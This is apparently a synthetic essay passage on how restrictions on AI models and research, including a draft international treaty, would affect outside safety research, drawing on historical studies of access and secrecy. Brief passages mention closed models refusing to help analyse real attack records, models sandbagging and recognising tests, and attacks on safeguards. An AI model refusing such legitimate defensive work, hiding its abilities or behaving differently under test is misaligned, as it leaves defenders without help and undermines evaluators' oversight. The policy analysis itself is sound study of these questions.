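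Red teams that risk breaking a company's terms of service are in a similar position to the early oncomouse users. The oncomouse result is some evidence that a legal safe harbour would increase research even if it gave nobody deeper access.

The study's main weakness is the timing of the agreements. NIH negotiated them because scientists had complained for years, and if it succeeded just as the mice were becoming more useful, citations would have risen anyway. Murray and colleagues found no significant rise before the agreements, but their year-by-year estimates are imprecise because the agreements covered so few mice, only 28 of them Cre-lox. Some laboratories may also have switched from knock-out mice, in which case part of the increase was research that would have happened anyway.

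These figures come from the 2009 draft. In the published version, Murray and colleagues (2016) also found more newcomers and more varied research, and added that scientists did not create fewer new mice after the agreements. The last result is evidence against the common objection that open access discourages invention. It may not apply to AI companies, which have far more money at stake in their models than laboratories have in their mice.

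### Deposits in public collections

Biological resource centres keep materials such as cell lines, check their identity and send copies to other laboratories. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) measures how citations to a paper change when the material it first described arrives at one of these centres, often years after publication. It compares that change with the change for papers whose materials had not just arrived at a centre.

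In a July 2002 draft, Furman and Stern estimated that a deposit increased citations by 81%. Because the estimate is early, its size is less reliable than its direction. In a later version (2006), they found that the effect grew with time.

Furman and Stern also found that the centres tended to receive materials from papers that already differed from other papers. Comparing each paper with its own earlier record removes any permanent difference in quality. The main remaining threat is that a centre may acquire a material just as demand for it is rising, which this comparison does not correct for. Furman and Stern argue that many deposits happened for reasons unrelated to the material, which makes this less likely.

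The centres reduce the cost of getting a material and also assure researchers that different laboratories are studying the same one. If two laboratories order the same cell line and their results differ, they know the cells are not the cause. Researchers get the same assurance from open weights, but not from a closed model that its developer can change.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

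From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their patent applications secret, a power it later used against cryptographers. It issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, covering about one application in 25, and inventors could not appeal. On 30 November 1945, the government cancelled almost all the remaining orders, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

Officials chose important patents to keep secret, so Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, could not measure the effect of secrecy by simply comparing those patents with others. On average, later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as others of the same type and year, which would have made it look as if secrecy made inventions more influential.

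Gross compared long secrecy with short secrecy. A secrecy order delayed a patent filed in 1940 or 1941 by about two and a half years, but hardly delayed one filed in 1945. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret and ordinary patents of the same type, then checked whether the gap changed as secrecy became shorter.

Across all patents, the likelihood of citation did not change significantly. But among firms and inventors without contracts for war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the change in ordinary patents. Contractors' patents showed no such effect. There was a good reason to separate the contractors, even though a result found in only part of a sample is often a warning sign. Contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with suppliers and other approved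 people.

Most of the difference came from patents filed three or four years later, and it faded after that. Long secrecy therefore seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up inventions without making people permanently forget the original ones.

The effect on the firms lasted longer. Firms that received secrecy orders for a larger share of their applications in a technology were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the difference persisted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without war contracts reacted most. Some firms may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets, which would not appear in patent records.

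The main threat to Gross's result is that officials might have changed their standards for secrecy during the war. If they became more selective, the secret patents of 1945 would have been better than those of 1940, and secrecy would look more harmful than it was. Gross found little sign of this. Features that usually predict citations, such as a patent's length, stayed stable. Firms' citations to their own secret patents also did not show the same pattern, as he would expect if secrecy was the cause, because a firm knows about its own inventions.

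The secrecy orders also seem to have kept technology out of public view. Gross identified new technical words in the titles of secret patents and searched for them in other patents and in books. Their use jumped only in 1945, when the secrecy ended. His study is evidence that wartime secrecy could be effective as well as harmful.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

The First World War interrupted the exchange of published research between countries. Afterwards, Allied scientists boycotted their German, Austrian, Hungarian and Bulgarian colleagues until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured delays in journal deliveries using the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war and about 500 days in 1917. The delivery time for *Nature*,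 which came from Britain, rose from 10 days to 27.

Citations of recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Scientists kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers, which suggests that they mostly didn't know about the new ones, rather than avoiding them out of hostility.

Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 to find out whether the isolation reduced the scientists' own output. They compared fields that had depended on leading research from the other side with those that had depended on leading research from home. For example, 32% of the leading research that American biochemists cited before the war came from the other side, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists.

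The results imply that American biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year after 1914 than they would have if their output had changed in line with American biologists' output. For Italian physicists, who relied unusually heavily on research from the other side, the estimated loss was 55% relative to a field that relied only on leading research from home. The affected scientists also produced less work that led to Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

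Losing access to the best research did the most harm. Depending on the most-cited 1% of foreign papers had about twice the estimated effect of depending on the top 3%. By 1927 the German chemistry journal was reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, but the gap in output had still not closed by 1930.

The war disrupted science in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in the same field, on the same side and in the same year. They also accounted for war deaths and repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. The results held up well, but the study cannot isolate the effect of missing papers because the war and boycott also stopped people from meeting. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

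### How far the numbers apply to AI safety research

The pattern of who gained and lost is more likely to apply to AI than the percentages, which are not forecasts. A 30% increase in citations to a mouse, for example, does not mean that a new open-weight model would produce 30% more safety papers. Newcomers gained most from the mice, and inventors without government contracts lost most from secrecy. External AI safety research has many people in both positions, including the thousands who do short fellowships. A restriction that barely affected established evaluators with government connections could still keep many newcomers out.

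The result on the top 1% of papers is also relevant, since most proposed restrictions apply to the newest models and most powerful methods. Judging a rule's damage by how many papers or models it leaves untouched would therefore underestimate it. But scientists in 1914 lost access to whole countries' research, and no current AI proposal goes nearly that far.

AI research moves much faster than the research in these studies. A delay of two and a half years reduced follow-up work on wartime inventions, but radar and synthetic rubber were still useful in 1945. A finding about language models could be out of date after the same delay, so temporary secrecy in AI can do permanent damage. Because the field moves so quickly, governments should also be able to end secrecy sooner if a finding is dangerous because it applies to current models.

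Most AI researchers post papers online before any journal has reviewed them, so others can respond within weeks. Short delays therefore add up. If four papers each build on the one before, as several did after the discovery of emergent misalignment, and each has to wait three months for official approval, the fourth comes out a year late. But online papers are much harder to contain than printed journals, which a blockade could keep out of Boston.

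AI systems now do part of the research, which could make a restriction less harmful or more harmful. An outsider with a capable AI agent might rediscover a withheld method in weeks, rather than the years a wartime inventor would have needed. But the agent could not examine a model's activations without access to them. The best agents also run on closed models, so an order like the one in June 2026 could cut off a researcher's AI agent as well as the model she was studying.

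### Measuring the effect on AI research directly

Dunivin counted scientific papers that used open-weight models. Without the models they used, some of the researchers would have used a closed model or an older open one and reached the same result, so the count alone does not measure the effect of access. Estimating that effect requires a change in access and a comparison group.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 would be hard to use to measure how access to a model affects research. A study could compare research that needs a reasoning model's activations with research that needs only its text, but interpretability researchers might have turned to reasoning models at a different rate from everyone else even without R1. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier, so there is little earlier data in which to check this, and interest in the subject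 was already growing quickly.

Meta's first LLaMA model would have offered a good comparison between approved and unapproved researchers if its weights had not leaked so soon. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 does not offer a good comparison either, because Americans also lost access and cannot serve as the comparison group. The shutdown was also too short to have much visible effect on the number of papers.

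The staged return of Mythos 5 gave some institutions access and left others without it. But officials chose which institutions to approve, just as they chose which patents to make secret, and the approved institutions probably differed from the rest in funding and expertise. A study comparing the two groups would have to show that they had been developing in similar ways before the staged return.

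Counting papers is also becoming less informative. When AI can write much of a paper, a group could publish twice as many without learning twice as much. Counting flaws that developers confirmed or results that other groups replicated would be better, although both take longer to collect.

A developer could produce much stronger evidence by holding a lottery for access. Suppose 200 qualified researchers apply for white-box access to a closed model and the developer has room for 100. If it chose the 100 at random, any large difference between the two groups' later work would probably be due to the access. The comparison might still underestimate the benefit, because the researchers without access could read the winners' papers and build on them.

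## The case for restriction and whether alignment research can be exempted

Restrictions can slow useful research, but if open publication were helping someone build an AI system that nobody could control, restricting it would be worth a few years of lost papers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety work takes time, and that developers who reach each new stage of AI before they know how to make it safe will eventually fail, perhaps catastrophically.

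### Why limits on chips may not be enough

Governments could try to slow AI by limiting access to chips, but developers also make progress by finding better algorithms, the techniques used to design and train models. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a roughly threefold reduction each year, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

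Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train today. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years at full speed to train it. If the number of operations needed fell threefold every year, it would be 81 times smaller after four years, and the same chips could finish in about nine days. A limit on chips would have to become stricter every year, until it covered ordinary computers.

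Limiting chips would not do much to stop people from finding better algorithms either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 techniques behind the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. These figures cover only the experiments in each published paper, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale. The computing used to develop new techniques has also more than doubled each year, so future discoveries may be harder to make with so little computing.

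Barnett's list is also evidence that rivals learn from one another's papers. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 techniques listed for its own model, and the rest came from other groups. Nobody can take back a useful technique once thousands of people have read about it. This argument for restriction weakens as companies publish less, because a rule on publication would then mostly affect researchers outside those companies.

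Companies also find it hard to keep techniques secret. A thief has to copy weights from a computer that holds them, but an employee can give away a technique in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for techniques to leak and describe five levels of protection. The lowest two levels mostly require ordinary good practice, while the highest two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company with that much security would probably admit very few outside auditors, since a glimpse of a screen can reveal a technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave companies to decide which techniques justify this much protection.

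### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Even a finding that helps attackers may be worth publishing if it helps defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the main factors:

- whether attackers or defenders would have learned the same thing anyway
- whether they have the skill and resources to use it
- how many more people would work on a defence after publication
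- whether an effective defence exists, and how easily it can spread

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse for publishing that another group would soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

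Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, because a company can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that AI research is often more like the locks, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. They expect publication to increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. But they deliberately left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion covers only part of the decision about whether to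 publish.

These factors often favour publishing alignment research. For example, the few companies that fine-tune powerful models could act quickly on the discovery of emergent misalignment. Defence is harder for open-weight models, because nobody can update every copy. The case for publishing new attacks on safeguards is more mixed, because a developer can add a filter to a closed model fairly quickly, but the underlying weakness may remain.

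### Whom a restriction delays

Withholding a model achieves less if attackers can soon get a similar one elsewhere. Commey (2026) analyzed this problem mathematically for open weights in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal a model, copy it or wait for a foreign one. Defenders may also find a substitute, but opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.

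Each group finds substitutes at a rate λ, and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting example sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model would give it to everyone immediately, so the expected gain in a group's ability at that date is:

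gain = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. If q is 1 for both groups, the gain after one year is 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders, so defenders would lose more than those attackers if the model were withheld. Commey's main result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

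The result reverses if defenders are faster than attackers, and Commey has no data on either rate. Opportunistic attackers also make release less attractive, because their λ is close to zero, which gives them nearly the full gain of 1.

Commey then compared four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with few safeguards. Early access was narrowly the best in the starting example. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% and permanent control in 18%. The share for permanent control ranged from 8% to 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the assumptions. These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey tried, not the odds that a policy is right.

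Early access helps only if the selected defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's starting rates, the chance of this is 72% with 1.72 years of early access, the best length in the starting example. It falls to 7% with 11 days, the time between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how restrictions can delay defenders. According to Commey, the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers.

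The case for withholding weights becomes stronger as models become more dangerous. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* roughly estimates that open-weight models that can help amateurs make biological weapons would kill 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. It still argues that the benefits, including help for outside safety research, probably outweigh this harm. But it argues that releases will probably become harmful once models can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Better access to closed models would also weaken the case for release. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models, so withholding only those would do the field less harm.

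### The draft international agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has produced the most detailed proposal for restricting AI research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that better algorithms would otherwise undo the treaty's limits on chips. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

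The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, which could use only techniques on an official list. Anyone could do smaller runs without permission.

These limits would not affect most fine-tuning experiments. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on the 6,000 examples of insecure code from the emergent misalignment study, assuming 500 tokens per example, would take 6 × 32 billion × 3 million operations, or about 6 × 10¹⁷. A researcher could repeat this about 17,000 times before reaching the lower limit.

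She would have more trouble with the largest open-weight models. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so she would probably have to study it under official monitoring.

Article VIII of the draft restricts research as well as training. It covers training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computing needed. It also covers research into better AI chips and into methods for training powerful models outside monitored facilities. Officials would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research,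 and nobody could publish, teach, fund or supervise prohibited research.

The draft encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. The nearest equivalent is a clause in Article IV that lets officials allow larger training runs for "safety evaluations" and other activities they consider safe.

MIRI's researchers have also published a broader version, Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*. It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make those models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

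### Three papers near and far from the line

A government could exempt safety research, but the same work often serves both safety and capability, and the same companies pursue both. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* points out that two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers of more capable AI.

Training from human feedback is the standard example of alignment research that also advanced capabilities. The developer uses people's comparisons of answers to build a reward model, then trains the original model to score well on it. Safety researchers helped develop the method to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. It also turned language models into products that millions of people wanted to use, and Barnett counts it as algorithmic progress.

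Some papers are easy to classify under the draft's definition. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al.) compares ways of reading a model's activations. It would be exempt under either version because the research used existing language models and did not make any of them more capable.

Either version would restrict *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers. It introduced the transformer, the design used in almost all current language models, and the team trained its models on only one machine with eight chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer made training 7.2 times more efficient, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. But a reviewer in 2017 might have approved the paper, because its main experiments were on translation and the draft encourages research on specific applications.

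The disputed paper is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which OpenAI published in 2022. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The training also made models more truthful, but somewhat worse on a few standard tests.

Under the narrower version, a supporter of the paper could argue that the training mostly got the model to use knowledge it already had. A critic could reply that a model that does what people ask is more capable in the way that matters most. Under the broader version, the paper would almost certainly be restricted despite its value for safety, because getting better answers from a model more than 100 times smaller makes AI more efficient to use.

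Auditors could face similar disputes. The fine-tuning that restored hidden abilities in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game is useful to evaluators, but a more general version might also help a developer get better performance from an ordinary model.

An exemption could depend on the purpose of the research or on its likely effects. A purpose test would be easy to abuse, because a company could describe most work on training as an attempt to make models more reliable. An effects test would be harder to abuse, but reviewers would have to predict what others will do with a paper, which would have been very difficult in 2017.

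### Who would decide, and how long it would take

Under MIRI's draft, a research office with a representative from each member country would decide what to restrict. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the restrictions immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from both the United States and China. A researcher could ask whether her project was allowed, but Article VIII sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal.

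*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) had earlier argued that publication decisions need a legitimate process, because otherwise companies could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. It also suggested assessing risks at the start of a project, before the paper is finished.

Scher makes a similar suggestion in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions or help prevent violations. High-risk groups would register their plans in advance, and software could do much of the review. This would help honest researchers avoid breaking the rules by accident, although nobody can reliably predict what a project will find.

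Fast screening software would help some researchers more than others. Suppose it clears 95% of safety papers in a day, and officials take 90 days to review the rest, about as long as the new American review body for risky biology is allowed. The average wait would be about five and a half days, but one paper in 20 would wait three months. Those papers would probably include many of the new training methods, and therefore many of the new defences.

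Many researchers would probably avoid work near the boundary. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, which is the purpose of a ban. He does not estimate how much permitted research would disappear with it, but he does warn that badly designed restrictions could cause collateral damage. The draft bans supervising prohibited research as well as doing it, so professors would have a strong reason to steer students away from topics that might be prohibited. Under Article IX, governments could also interview people in adjacent areas and monitor their employment, and alignment researchers who train models would be obvious candidates.

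The rules would also bind open researchers much more reliably than secret projects, because a university group that published its work would be easy to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight H100s in the world, and about half the techniques in Barnett's list needed no more than that. Secret projects could therefore escape detection, though whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might catch some. In the United States, the government would also have to overcome the First Amendment's limits on prior restraint, which Mark and Scher consider one of the largest obstacles to classifying AI research.

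### A narrow list with fast review

Governments could avoid many of these problems by banning a short list of topics and allowing everything else. The list might cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training them on computers in different places, and chip design. If officials didn't object to a paper within two weeks, researchers could publish it. An essay from Forethought suggests an even narrower rule, under which an international AI project would have a monopoly only on training runs that are both very large and meant to produce AI that can automate AI research.

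This is a good reply for auditing. Auditors mostly examine models that already exist, so they could continue to test for dangerous abilities, attack safeguards, train probes and steer activations without asking permission. Most interpretability papers would also be unaffected. A short list would be easier for a student without a lawyer to understand, too.

The reply is weaker for alignment research that changes how developers train models. If the list left out post-training, companies could use it to make models much more capable. If the list included it, officials would have to review new versions of training from human feedback and many defences against emergent misalignment. They could approve harmless work quickly, but they would first have to identify it.

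Governments would also find it hard to keep the list short. Scher and colleagues want officials to be able to add topics quickly because a discovery as important as the transformer could come with little warning. They have a point, since a fixed list might miss the most dangerous research. But a researcher could then start a permitted project that became illegal before she finished it. A rule protecting projects already under way would prevent this, but it would also let some dangerous work continue.

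### Auditing if AI progress slows

If restrictions did slow AI, outside auditors would have more time. MIRI's draft would let companies keep running their existing models, so people would still need to find the faults in them. An evaluator who now gets a week with a new model could study it for years, and other groups could repeat her work before the model became obsolete. Open-weight models would also stay useful longer, because closed models would pull ahead of them more slowly.

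Under Scher's proposal, auditors would also have the new job of testing models for unexplained improvements, which might reveal that someone was using prohibited methods. Such tests could only justify further investigation, because developers cannot yet reliably predict a model's abilities from its training, and models are getting better at recognising tests. And the auditors would need access to the models, which a secret project would not give them.

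The treaty's end could also depend on alignment research. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is a strong research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems. If the rules kept outsiders from publishing new alignment methods or checking one another's results, that record would take longer to build, and the restrictions might last longer than necessary.
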